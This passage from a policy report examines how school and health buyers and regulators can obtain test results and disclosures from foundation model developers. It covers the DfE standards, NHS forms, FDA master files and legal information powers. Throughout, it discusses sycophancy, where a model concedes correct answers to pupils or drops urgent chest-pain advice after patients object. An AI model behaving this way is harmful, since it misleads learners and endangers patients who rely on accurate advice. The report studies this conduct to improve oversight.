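However, the DfE sets no test or pass mark for sycophancy. The tutoring firm could tell the model not to flatter pupils, try a dozen questions, see no flattery and declare the product compliant. The tutor might then stop congratulating the girl but still concede that she is right. The same weakness could undermine the rule about full solutions, if the tutor refuses a pupil's first two requests for the answer but grants the third.

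Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomed the update but suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet it. This is a guess by someone who worked on a consultation with pupils, but it seems reasonable. A firm can enforce some correct answers itself, for example by checking arithmetic with a separate program, but it would struggle to do this for an argument about the causes of the First World War.

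A buyer could close much of this gap by adding one condition. It could write 200 conversations in which a pupil rejects a correct explanation three times, and require each bidder to run them and hand over the transcripts. At three minutes a transcript, a teacher could mark each bidder's set in ten hours.

### Which answers the tutoring firm already has

The table compares the standards with the eight questions and separates what the firm knows from what it would have to get from the model's developer.

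| Question | What the DfE standards require | What the firm can answer alone | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Nothing on the underlying model | The model name and version it requests | Changes behind that name |
| Known failures | A risk assessment | Failures in its own tests | Failures the developer or other customers found |
| Results for groups | Testing with varied users | Results for its own pupils, if it tests enough of them | Earlier results for the model |
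| Safeguards | Filtering and resistance to tampering | Its own filters and settings | How the built-in safeguards work |
| Changes and notice | Tests before each release | Its own release dates | Notice of changes to the model |
| Past incidents | A complaints procedure | Complaints from its own schools | Incidents in other products |
| Training and test data | Limits on training with pupils' work and data | What it sends to the developer, and its own test data | The model's training and test data |
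| Logs | Records of prompts and responses | Its own records | What the developer keeps, and for how long |

The firm can answer the question about groups almost entirely on its own, because it can test its product with nine-year-olds or second-language pupils. It can also account for its own logs. It can answer the other six questions only in part. Even to meet the duty to test a new model before release, the firm has to know when the model has changed.

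The DfE could at least add the model's name and version to the information suppliers must provide, which would take a supplier almost no extra work.

### Who checks

The standards do not name a body to check compliance or set a penalty for failure. A school can decline to buy, and a supplier that also breaks data protection or online safety law may face action under those laws. Otherwise, there is often only the supplier's word that it complies.

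Suppliers have been quick to explain how they meet the standards. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), a platform for teachers with over 380,000 users, published a table covering each one. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the DfE to develop the standards. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* shows schools what strong and weak answers from a supplier look like, using the company's own spoken maths tutor as an example. Such pages are useful because a school can hold a company to a specific public statement, but a company is unlikely to publish a question that its own product fails.

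In written evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute argued that certification and procurement schemes for education technology rely heavily on suppliers' own documents, with little independent checking of how systems behave. Schools are poorly placed to do that checking. *Assessment of the education technology market in England* (Bolibruchova, Hugill and colleagues, 2026), commissioned by the DfE, found that schools had uneven knowledge of AI, had little time to try out tools and tended to rely on informal evidence. The researchers interviewed only 20 schools, but people in schools would probably recognise the description.

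The government is now moving towards certification. It had earlier rejected calls for statutory standards and said only that it would "consider consulting" on a certification scheme, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. On 10 November 2026 the DfE published a consultation on a scheme it would run itself. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that certification would focus on whether products meet safety requirements, and that ministers may make participation compulsory if few suppliers join. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

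A compulsory scheme would be regulation rather than a purchasing condition. A voluntary scheme could still improve the information schools get if the DfE asks for evidence about the model and tests some products itself. If it only collects the declarations that suppliers already publish, the scheme will give schools a badge but little new information.

### Australia's shared assessment

Australia and New Zealand already have a common vetting scheme, Safer Technologies for Schools, or ST4S. Education Services Australia runs it on behalf of the Australian states and territories, the Catholic and independent school sectors, and New Zealand's education ministry. A supplier goes through one assessment, and all of these authorities can use the result.

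The scheme has real force where an education authority tells its schools to follow the ratings. Under the Victorian Department of Education's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* policy, schools must not adopt tools that the scheme has rated non-compliant, high risk or "non-participating". The last category matters most for disclosure, because a supplier that declines to answer loses the same customers as one that gives bad answers.

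ST4S piloted an AI module covering security, privacy and safety. In a later version of the criteria, it sought more information on how products integrate AI services and on the terms of service that govern the models. These questions extend beyond the software firm to the developer of the model it uses. Assessors could learn from the terms, for instance, that a developer excludes users under 13 or may change the model without notice. To learn how often the model abandons a correct answer, they would have to ask for test results or run their own conversations with it.

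### The NHS uses a similar form

Health services also make purchases depend on disclosure. The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) are baseline requirements for software in England's National Health Service (NHS) and adult social care. The manufacturer fills in a form and has to show that its product meets the criteria. NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* describes completing the form as "not legally required" but essential, because buyers review it during procurement.

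Suppose an NHS hospital wants to offer the symptom-advice device to its patients. Clinical safety is one of the five areas in the criteria, and a separate NHS standard, DCB0129, requires the manufacturer to keep a log of hazards and how it controls them. One hazard might be that a patient talks the software out of giving urgent advice, and the control might be a fixed rule for chest pain. The hospital could ask what evidence the manufacturer has from the model's developer. But if the manufacturer has never heard of the fault, the log will not include it, and the form gives the manufacturer no new right to information from the developer.

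NHS England's *Conduct a DTAC assessment* says buyers should carry out the assessment even when a supplier offers the product as a trial. Exempting trials would leave a loophole, because software in a free pilot can reach patients before anyone has negotiated a contract.

In February 2026 NHS England introduced a version of its DTAC form with 25% fewer questions, after suppliers and NHS bodies had found the process too demanding. Many of the questions removed were already included in other NHS forms, according to the NHS Innovation Service's *Updated NHS England Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form and guidance* (2026). Adding eight questions about the model would probably meet resistance, so it would be better to let a developer answer them once for all its customers.

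### Free chatbots and small districts

Purchasing conditions have no effect when nobody buys the product, because the developer loses no sale by ignoring a school's questions. Bolibruchova and colleagues report rapid uptake of ChatGPT and Claude in schools for lesson planning and administration, and pupils can use free chatbots at home without the school knowing. An opinion piece in Schools Week pointed out that ChatGPT's terms required children to be at least 13 and to have parental consent, which is difficult for a school to obtain properly.

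Authorities can regain some influence by setting conditions on the use of a product, not just its purchase. Victoria's rule covers tools that schools adopt, whether or not they pay for them, and the DfE's standards cover products that anyone makes "accessible for use in educational settings". A school can therefore refuse to put a free chatbot on its devices. It has little control over what pupils use on their own phones, where a consumer regulator that can order companies to answer questions about children has a better chance of exerting influence.

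A small district has little bargaining power with the developer of the model its tutoring firm uses. Suppose the district has 2,000 pupils and pays the firm $10 a year for each, and the firm passes a tenth of that to the developer. The district is then worth $20,000 a year to the firm but only $2,000 to the developer. It can probably get the firm's own test results but is very unlikely to get the developer's.

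The firm may not have much more influence. Bolibruchova and colleagues counted 74 UK companies in personalised learning, the category closest to the invented service. Together they had 513 employees and £77 million in turnover, or about seven employees and £1 million per company. If all 74 wrote to the same developer, it would receive much the same questions 74 times, from customers it could do without.

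### Buying together or buying direct

Pooled purchasing would strengthen districts' bargaining position and reduce their workload. If every US district marked the 200 conversations separately, they would spend about 130,000 hours in total on a single product, whereas one shared assessment would take ten hours. A joint buyer could also repeat the test whenever the model changed. For privacy, districts already use a standard agreement that lets one district adopt the terms another has negotiated with a supplier.

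A ministry could go further by commissioning the product. The DfE is planning an AI tutoring programme meant to help disadvantaged pupils, and tutors, who worry about a lack of human oversight, have asked it to consult them first, as Kenney reports in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (2026). Before choosing a supplier, the DfE could require each bidder to provide written answers from the developer of the model it uses. The DfE would have much less influence after announcing a winner, since ministers would not want to cancel the programme over missing test results.

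Even a large buyer, such as a ministry, may not get the information it asks for. If only three or four developers offer a good enough model and all of them refuse, the ministry must either accept less information or do without a model. A joint buyer that picks a single model for many schools exposes all their pupils to any fault in it, so it has more reason than any one school to insist on the information.

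The simplest case is a developer selling an education edition of its own chatbot. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer such editions to schools or universities. The developer is then the supplier, so a buyer could ask it all eight questions directly, and it cannot reply that a company further up the supply chain holds the information. The answers would also help the tutoring firm's customers if the firm rents the same model and the contract allows the buyer to share them. The education edition may have different instructions and safeguards from the API version, so the buyer should ask which results apply to both.

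### Terms that buyers have obtained

There is little public evidence that buyers have used this influence on developers. In January 2025, UKAuthority's *Minister announces AI and tech surge for English schools* reported that technology companies "have agreed" to the DfE's original expectations. This shows that a ministry can get large companies to accept a common set of requirements without legislation. But the companies agreed to safeguards such as better filtering, which is different from handing over test results, and they did so a year before the DfE added sycophancy to its expectations.

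US federal agencies have more buying power than any school district, but the best-known terms they obtained in 2025 concerned price. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to agencies for $1. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies that buy large language models to obtain the developer's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way to report problems. The instruction does not apply to school districts, though a state could copy it for its own schools. A developer could meet much of it by sending a system card it has already published, so a district that wants to know whether an AI tutor gives in when students push back would have to add that question itself.

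## Confidential files lodged with the regulator

A developer that won't show its test results to a device maker or a school district may be willing to show them to a regulator. The FDA has a procedure for this, created for suppliers of ordinary parts, materials and services. The supplier lodges a master file, a confidential file that its customers may cite but not read.

Suppose a chemical company sells a coating to several catheter makers. The FDA needs to know what is in the coating to judge whether a catheter is safe. The company is willing to tell the FDA but not the catheter makers, who could then make the coating themselves. It can lodge a single confidential file with the FDA, which also saves it from preparing the same documents for every catheter maker's application.

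### How a device master file works

For the coating, the procedure in FDA's *Device Master Files* would run as follows.

1. The coating company sends the file to the FDA with a signed cover letter. The FDA acknowledges it and gives it a number.
2. The company writes a letter of authorisation for each catheter maker. The letter identifies the file and the catheter, and allows the FDA to consult the file when it reviews that product. The company can add restrictions.
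3. The catheter maker includes the letter in its own application.
4. An FDA reviewer consults the file while assessing the application.
5. If the company plans to change the coating, it tells the catheter makers beforehand and amends the file.

Reviewers have little reason to open the file before step 4. FDA guidance from before 1997 describes a master file as a "working document" that stays in the agency's document centre until an application refers to it. The FDA's acknowledgement is therefore not an approval, and a file that describes a serious fault could go unread for months.

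The FDA requires the file to have some substance and to include information that the supplier can reasonably regard as a trade secret or commercially confidential, but does not otherwise prescribe its contents. A developer could not meet these requirements by submitting only a system card it had already published.

The supplier accepts some risks by filing. The FDA may inspect its facilities while reviewing a customer's application, and freedom of information law protects only the parts of the file that are truly confidential. The customer also bears a risk, because errors or omissions in the file may hurt the customer's application, and the customer cannot read the file to find them.

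### The precedent in medicines

Drug makers use a similar system. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc gives the example of a company that makes gel capsules. The company may not want to share its ingredients or methods, but the FDA needs them to assess a drug that comes in the capsule.

The FDA's public list of drug master files has tens of thousands of entries, though many are inactive. Suppliers file them largely because their customers cannot get a drug approved without the information. Foundation model developers do not face this pressure, since medical customers are a small part of their business.

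When an FDA reviewer finds a deficiency in a drug master file, the agency sends the details to the supplier. It tells the drug maker only that the deficiency exists and what general subject it concerns. The drug maker then has to wait for the supplier to fix it.

The law firm Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) considers such files for AI models used in drug development. It explains that one category of drug master file first requires a letter of intent, in which the supplier should say what the file will contain and why that information could not go into an ordinary application. Covington also advises suppliers to consider that some details of drug master files become public. A developer might not want competitors to know that it had filed, but other regulators could learn from a public listing that there was a file to ask about.

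### The FDA's idea for foundation models

The discussion paper of 18 August 2026 proposes a "Foundation Model Device Master File". The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA has not adopted the idea. The proposal is a response to the difficulty that device makers, and possibly the FDA, have in learning about another company's model, as MedTech Dive notes.

Filing would be voluntary and open to both developers and cloud platforms. A developer may not need to wait for new rules, because the file would use the existing programme. According to Innolitics, the FDA had already suggested, in its minutes of a 2024 meeting, a master file for a model that forms part of someone else's device. There is also a precedent for the FDA acting before formal policy is in place. Covington notes that it accepted the first plans for pre-agreed device changes as early as 2020, several years before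 Congress authorised them.

The first column below follows Hall Render's account of the proposed contents. The others apply them to the symptom-advice device.

| Proposed content | Reason to hide it from the device maker | What the device maker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Strong: competitors could copy it | Very little |
| Origin of the training data | Often strong | Avoid test questions the model may have seen |
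| Supported uses | None | Check that advice to patients is among them |
| Known limitations and failure modes | Mostly reputation | Add a fixed rule for chest pain |
| Results on health benchmarks | Weak | Decide what to test most heavily |
| Results for subgroups | Weak | Restrict the device's use, or test those groups further |
| Safeguards | Some details could help attackers | Avoid weakening them by accident |
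| Commitments about updates | None | Plan its retesting |
| Availability of audit logs | None | Arrange access before something goes wrong |

Only the architecture, the training data and parts of the safeguards need much secrecy. The device maker could use most of the rest to make its product safer. If the developer puts everything in the confidential file, an FDA reviewer will learn that the model gives in to insistent patients, but the device maker, which could add a safeguard, will not. The reviewer could ask the device maker to test patients who argue, without revealing why, but that would be a roundabout way to warn it.

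European medicines regulators have a better arrangement, in which the equivalent file for a drug's active ingredient has two parts, one that the drug maker reads and one that only the authorities see. The first part must contain enough information for the drug maker to take responsibility for the ingredient. A foundation model file could be divided the same way, with failure modes and update commitments in the part that device makers can read.

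The FDA asks two questions about weaknesses in its own idea. In Question 25, it acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. In Question 24, it asks how device makers should detect a developer's updates to its model and judge their effects, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

### Positions in the consultation

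RAPS reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments. Some of the main disagreements, about who should be responsible and whether new rules are needed, indirectly affect master files.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents both foundation model providers and device makers, whose interests differ here. A device maker would benefit from a file that the model's developer has to prepare. The Chamber opposed letting a broad risk rating automatically decide a device's regulatory route, and it wanted industry and standards bodies to help write the tests. It might well object if the FDA put every device without a model file on a slower route. But it also wanted evaluations to identify where a system is and isn't reliable, and developers' records of known failures would make that much easier.

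Vaidya reports that healthcare providers want technology companies to answer for these devices. A master file would only partly satisfy them. The developer would supply information, but the device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation, a position compatible with almost any view of master files.

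Earlier consultations produced similar divisions. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures. Healthcare Dive reports that in another consultation, on how AI devices perform in real use, patients asked for stronger reporting after sale and medical groups said manufacturers should do the reporting. Device companies again preferred the existing rules.

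Master files could appeal to both sides because they would give the FDA new information through an existing programme. However, patients would not see that information.

### One model, twelve devices and an update

Suppose the developer of the model behind the symptom-advice device lodges a file, and twelve device makers cite it. If a reviewer needs 100 hours to study the file the first time and ten hours to apply it to each later device, the FDA spends 210 hours on it, compared with 1,200 hours to study twelve separate sets of documents. The FDA could also use the file's number to find all twelve devices if one of them developed a problem.

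According to the file, the model abandoned correct advice in 120 of 2,000 test conversations with patients who argued. After all twelve devices have gone on sale, the developer announces a new version of the model and says it will retire the old one in 90 days.

The developer has to amend the file. It also has to tell all twelve makers before the change, since they cannot read the amendment. The FDA may not read the amendment promptly, because no maker has an application under review that refers to the file.

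This matters if the amendment contains worse results. Suppose the new version fails in 180 of the same 2,000 conversations, a clear deterioration. A device maker that runs only 200 conversations would expect 18 failures instead of 12, a difference that could easily be chance. The developer's larger test could therefore reveal a problem that each of the twelve makers might miss. Unless the developer also sends them the result, it could go unread in the file.

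Each maker then has to retest its finished device. The FDA's paper suggests comparing the results with those from before sale. It considers several ways to handle changes, and Arnold & Porter describes a range from keeping a record in the maker's own quality system to obtaining FDA authorisation first. The twelve devices might divide like this:

| Result of the retest | Devices | What the maker does |
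|---|---|---|
| No meaningful change | 7 | Records the tests and switches to the new version |
| A change that fits a plan the FDA has already authorised | 3 | Follows the plan and switches |
| A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | 2 | Applies to the FDA before switching |

The plan in the second row is a predetermined change control plan. In such a plan, a device maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

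Foundation models fit this system poorly because a device maker cannot describe in advance an update that another company has not yet designed. It could instead specify the result that any update must achieve. For example, the plan might allow any new version of the same model, provided the device maintains its urgent advice in at least 1,990 of 2,000 conversations with patients who object three times. The FDA would have to decide whether such an open-ended plan was specific enough. The plan would be easier to accept if the developer had also committed, in its master file, to say what it had changed and to repeat its own safety tests.

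The two makers that need FDA authorisation have a timing problem. The FDA aims to decide on a standard clearance application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. If a maker spends three weeks on testing and applies the next day, it will need about 111 days, but the old model will be available for only 90. The device would be offline for about three weeks, even without delays. A useful update commitment would therefore promise considerably more than 90 days' notice, or keep the old version available to medical customers until they had completed testing and obtained clearance.

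A developer that has a dispute with a device maker could withdraw its letter of authorisation before the FDA approves the device maker's application, and the device maker would then have to find the missing information elsewhere. The FDA does not let a supplier withdraw its authorisation once the agency has consulted the file and approved the customer's application.

Even after approval, the developer could refuse to write a letter for the next application or stop supplying the model. A catheter maker that lost its coating supplier could use up its remaining stock, but the maker of the symptom-advice device has no stock because the model runs on someone else's servers. The device would stop working, although the maker would still have permission to sell it.

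### Would developers file?

Voluntary filing can work only if developers want medical customers enough to make the effort. Large developers show an interest in health. OpenAI, for example, already devotes a chapter of its system card to health tests. Innolitics thinks helping customers through FDA review could set a developer apart from its competitors. But this advantage appears only once a developer files, because until then device makers have no better-documented model to switch to.

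Confidentiality would also have to remove developers' main objection to disclosure. It deals well with trade secrets, which the FDA has long experience of protecting, but does less about legal liability. A file on failure modes would show that the developer knew its model gave in to patients, and an injured patient's lawyers could ask a court to order the developer to produce its copy. The developer's internal test records already expose it to the same risk, but a master file would add proof that the developer knew device makers were using the model for patients. A developer whose terms exclude medical uses would be particularly reluctant to file a list of supported medical uses.

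A confidential file would help only if reviewers could use its contents. The FDA would judge the finished device, and reviewers could learn very little from a description of the model's architecture about whether a patient with chest pain will get the right advice. There is a much stronger case for including failure modes and subgroup results, which would help a reviewer decide which tests to ask for.

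A developer that chooses what to include in a master file can leave out embarrassing results, and the FDA's existing rules set no minimum contents. But knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, so a developer has more reason to be careful in a master file than in a blog post. The FDA could reduce omissions by publishing a short template and expecting developers to write "not tested" wherever they have no result.

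Finally, device makers will not press model developers very hard for a file if the FDA clears devices just as readily without one. To give them a reason, the FDA could expect more product testing when it knows little about the underlying model. Filing would remain voluntary, but a developer that refused would make its customers' applications slower and more expensive. This seems the most promising answer to the FDA's question about incentives. It would be hard on small firms whose model developers refuse to file or, in the case of open models, have moved on to other work. A cloud platform that hosts an open model could run the tests and lodge its own file.

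Voluntary files therefore seem likely to come from developers that already sell to hospitals, and to contain more about architecture and benchmarks than about embarrassing failures. The FDA might have to ask specifically about those failures, which it could do without new powers through the device makers' applications. Lenz thinks that the paper's suggestions for review before sale fit within existing processes, but that its ideas for controls after sale may need new legal authority. Requiring developers to update their files for devices already on sale would probably be among the controls that may need it.

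### Files without approvals

Education regulators rarely approve products or services, so a tutoring firm has no application to which it could attach a letter of authorisation. Ofsted could invite the model's developer to lodge a file, but no decision about the tutoring service would depend on it. The developer would gain little except goodwill, and inspectors would have no particular reason to read the file.

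The Department for Education is consulting on a certification scheme, which would create a decision that developers' files could inform. A tutoring firm applying for a certificate could cite the file lodged by its model's developer, and the same file could serve any of the UK's 74 personalised-learning companies that used that model. The department could also accept an alternative, such as the firm's own tests with pupils who push back, so that developers could not block their customers' certification. Australia's ST4S scheme could add such files more easily, because it already assesses products.

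Either body would need staff who could read a technical file and use it to form questions about teaching, and would need to reassure developers about secrecy. UK freedom of information law exempts information that a public body receives in confidence, but the separate exemption for commercially sensitive information requires the body to weigh the public interest in disclosure. The department could promise to resist a request for the developer's file, but it could not guarantee that every page would stay secret.

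## Legal powers to demand information

Lodging a master file is the developer's choice. To get answers from an unwilling developer, a regulator needs an information power, which is a legal power to require a named person to hand over documents, data or answers, with a penalty for refusal. Nearly every regulator has one, but five elements determine whether it is any use against a foundation model developer:

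1. Who the regulator may ask: only the firms it supervises, or anyone likely to hold the information.
2. For what purpose: to investigate a suspected breach, to decide about a particular product, or simply to study a market.
3. What the recipient must produce: existing documents, new written answers, or access to the model itself.
4. Where the power reaches, and in particular whether it binds a company with no office in the country.
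5. What the penalty is for refusing, delaying or misleading.

The usual obstacle for a sector regulator is the legal limit on whom it may ask for information and for what reason. Many powers cover only the firms the regulator supervises, which do not include the model's developer. Broader powers typically require a suspected breach of the law the regulator enforces, or a pending decision under that law. A model that gives in to insistent users, for example, does not in itself break any law on medical devices or schools.

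### What health and school regulators can demand

The FDA can inspect device makers and, since the end of 2022, can ask them for records without visiting. If a maker refuses an inspection, its devices become illegal to sell. The FDA could try to argue that these powers also cover the developer of a model supplied for a device, such as the symptom-advice device, because the legal definition of a device includes components. But its quality rules exempt companies that make only components, and the agency accepts that developers do not generally intend foundation models for use as devices.

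The MHRA has a more promising power. Under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, the UK government can serve an information notice to obtain what it needs to decide whether to take action over a device, such as suspending its sale. The recipient need not be a device maker, so a notice could apparently go to a model developer. However, a notice can only request information needed for such a decision. If the MHRA were considering action over the symptom-advice device, it could ask how that version of the model responds to patients who object, but it could not send the same question to every developer to find out which models have the fault.

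Ofsted's inspectors can examine a school's records, including those on its computers. A school that uses the tutoring service might have a contract, some usage reports and a few complaints, but it is very unlikely to have the developer's test results.

The table compares these powers with those of three bodies that can question developers directly: the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law; the UK Information Commission, the data protection regulator that many people still call the ICO; and the EU AI Office.

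| Power | Who must answer | Purpose | What they must produce | Reach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA inspection | Device makers | Checking compliance with device law | Records and access to premises | US, and foreign plants that supply it | Devices become illegal to sell; prosecution |
| MHRA information notice | Anyone with the relevant information | Deciding on action over a device | Information and records | Mainly the UK | Prosecution |
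| Ofsted inspection | Schools | Inspecting the school | The school's records | England | Prosecution for obstruction |
| FTC section 6(b) order | Most companies doing business in the US | Any study within its remit | Written answers and reports | US commerce; hard to enforce abroad | Court order; about $700 a day |
| Information Commission notices | Mainly organisations that handle personal data | Data protection | Documents, technical reports, interviews | Includes foreign companies serving people in the UK | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
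| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Developers of general-purpose models | Compliance with the AI Act; systemic risk | Documents, answers, access to the model | Any developer supplying the EU | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### The FTC's orders on companion chatbots

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions about their business even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. The purpose of a request therefore does not limit the FTC in the way it limits the MHRA.

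On 11 September 2025 the FTC sent orders demanding information to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm before release and monitor it afterwards, particularly harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement, how they design and approve characters, and what they tell users and parents about risks.

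Several of the companies the FTC questioned train foundation models. Their answers about testing could well mention sycophancy, since a companion chatbot that agrees with everything a lonely teenager types is an obvious danger. An education regulator would want to read those answers, but the FTC does not appear to have published them or a report on them.

Earlier studies suggest that a report might take between one and four years. The FTC sent orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. A study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, begun in January 2024, took about a year. Even a year is slow for the tutoring firm, because the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. The FTC also has to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so its reports often combine or anonymise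 the companies' answers. A school could learn that "some companies" had found a problem with flattery without learning whether its own supplier's model was affected.

A US federal agency generally needs White House clearance before asking ten or more companies the same questions, which helps explain why these studies tend to cover nine or fewer. A survey of every developer whose model is used in schools would probably need clearance.

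The daily penalty for ignoring an order adds up to roughly $255,000 a year, which a large developer would hardly notice. A federal court order to comply is the more serious threat.

### Technical reports for the UK data regulator

The Information Commission gained stronger powers in February 2026, when most of the remaining provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act took effect. *UK data watchdog to use new powers* (Hersey, 2026) reports that a senior official told lawmakers the Commission could now demand technical reports on models and summon witnesses. The report power is unusual because the Commission can require a company to commission and pay for a report from an expert the Commission approves, so it does not have to rely on documents the company already has.

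This power would be very useful to a health regulator. The MHRA, for example, could have an independent expert test how the model responds to patients who reject urgent advice. But the Information Commission can use the power only for data protection. It could ask two of the eight questions, about where the training data came from and how logs are handled, as far as they involve personal data. It would struggle to justify asking why a tutor agrees that a quarter is larger than a third. It would have a stronger case for asking about the symptom-advice device, because a statement that a man's chest pain is indigestion might count as inaccurate personal data about his health, but a data regulator is not well placed to judge the medical advice.

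On 8 October 2026 the ICO reported on its work with ten of the largest model developers. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) describes changes to the developers' data practices, whereas *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) describes commitments to improve. The difference matters because someone has to check later whether a company kept a commitment. Poireault traces the commitments to a call for evidence, which suggests that the regulator obtained them mostly by asking, though it also had compulsory powers.

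The Information Commission also published expectations for developers on subjects including transparency, the legal basis for using personal data and people's rights over their data. Jameson's *Mind the gap* finds that these expectations broadly match EU guidance but differ on documentation and on sensitive data, which includes health records. The Commission has reviewed ten developers on the same subjects at the same time, which no health or education regulator has done. However, it chose the subjects itself, and they did not include the sycophancy fault.

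### What the EU AI Office can require

Of the powers in the table, only the one in the EU's AI Act was designed for foundation models. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires it to keep and any additional information needed to assess whether it complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. A panel of independent scientific experts that advises the AI Office can ask the Commission to send a request.

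Article 92 of the EU AI Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. It can do so to assess compliance when the answers to an information request are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The developer must then provide access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes independent experts carrying out evaluations on the AI Office's behalf.

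MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. Testing for sycophancy would need none of these, because a tester with ordinary access can see whether the model gives in to pressure from the user. Inspecting the hosting infrastructure might still show which version of the model customers receive and which logs the developer keeps. Outsiders can otherwise learn these things only from the developer.

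The AI Office could ask about the chest-pain case to check compliance with Article 53, even though a fault in one medical device would not normally amount to a systemic risk. Article 53, described earlier, requires developers to give downstream firms a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations. The AI Office could therefore ask a developer what its tests had found about models that yield to insistent users, and whether it had told the device maker about those findings. The answer would contain the information that the health regulator needs, but whether the AI Office could pass it on is a separate legal question.

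### The first requests, in August 2026

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the AI Office could engage with developers only informally until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them. Its powers from that date also include requiring a developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The requests covered security and copyright, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk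 also received questions about their additional duties, which include testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. The Act required the AI Office to set a deadline in each request, but these deadlines do not appear to be public.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", a phrase that seems to come from EU competition law. Under that law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91 does not let developers decline, since it states that the developer or its representative "shall supply" the information. Mätzler, whose firm represents foundation model developers in the EU, found the AI Office very cooperative before August. He now thinks it expects developers to have their documents ready, a representative appointed and a method of compliance chosen. His firm sells representation,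 so he has a reason to stress the risk of being unprepared, but he has also dealt with the AI Office directly.

None of the reported subjects concerns health or education, which is understandable for a first round of questions after several hacking incidents. A device regulator therefore cannot assume that the AI Office has already asked what the regulator needs to know.

The AI Office also intends to keep talking to developers informally. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office has used them since 2025 to discuss systemic risks. Informal talks can be quicker and franker than a legal request, but developers can more easily avoid a question in them.

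### A developer with no local office

If the developer of the model behind the two products is based abroad and has no staff or property in the regulator's country, the regulator will find it hard to collect a fine, even where a law covers the developer.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its chatbot. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, but the order did not get it any useful information.

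In October 2025 Ofcom, the UK's communications and online safety regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000, plus a daily penalty, for not answering its information requests. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

The AI Act requires most developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The main exception is for free and open-source models without systemic risk. Article 91 requires the developer or its representative to answer the AI Office's requests for information. The representative gives the AI Office a contact inside the EU, but still depends on the developer for the facts.

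A sector regulator without such a rule can turn to the company it supervises. The MHRA could tell the device maker to obtain the test results, carry out equivalent tests itself or change to another model. The device maker has a reason to comply because it could lose its local business, even if the developer has none to lose. This would work less well for the tutoring service in England, because Ofsted can put pressure only on the school.

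### A chatbot that nobody sells as a doctor

A patient can also describe his chest pain to a general chatbot sold for writing emails, planning holidays and many other tasks. The model may change its answer after the same three objections, but the regulator has no device maker to question. The developer's knowledge that many people ask about symptoms would probably not by itself make the chatbot a medical device. An advertisement inviting patients to use it for diagnosis would be much stronger evidence of a medical purpose.

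Financial regulators have the same difficulty. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, though it would probably cover a tool built specifically to give financial advice, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

Users often do not know about this boundary. In an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026, only 40% correctly said that someone who took investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool had no formal route for recourse. In an FCA survey in July, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. That survey covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, so it is weak evidence about the wider population.

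A consumer or data protection regulator is in a better legal position to demand information about these chatbots because its powers do not depend on a medical or financial purpose. The FTC could ask how a chatbot responds to users who report chest pain without first proving that the chatbot is a medical device. It would need a clinician's help to write the question and judge the reply.

### Late answers and thin ones

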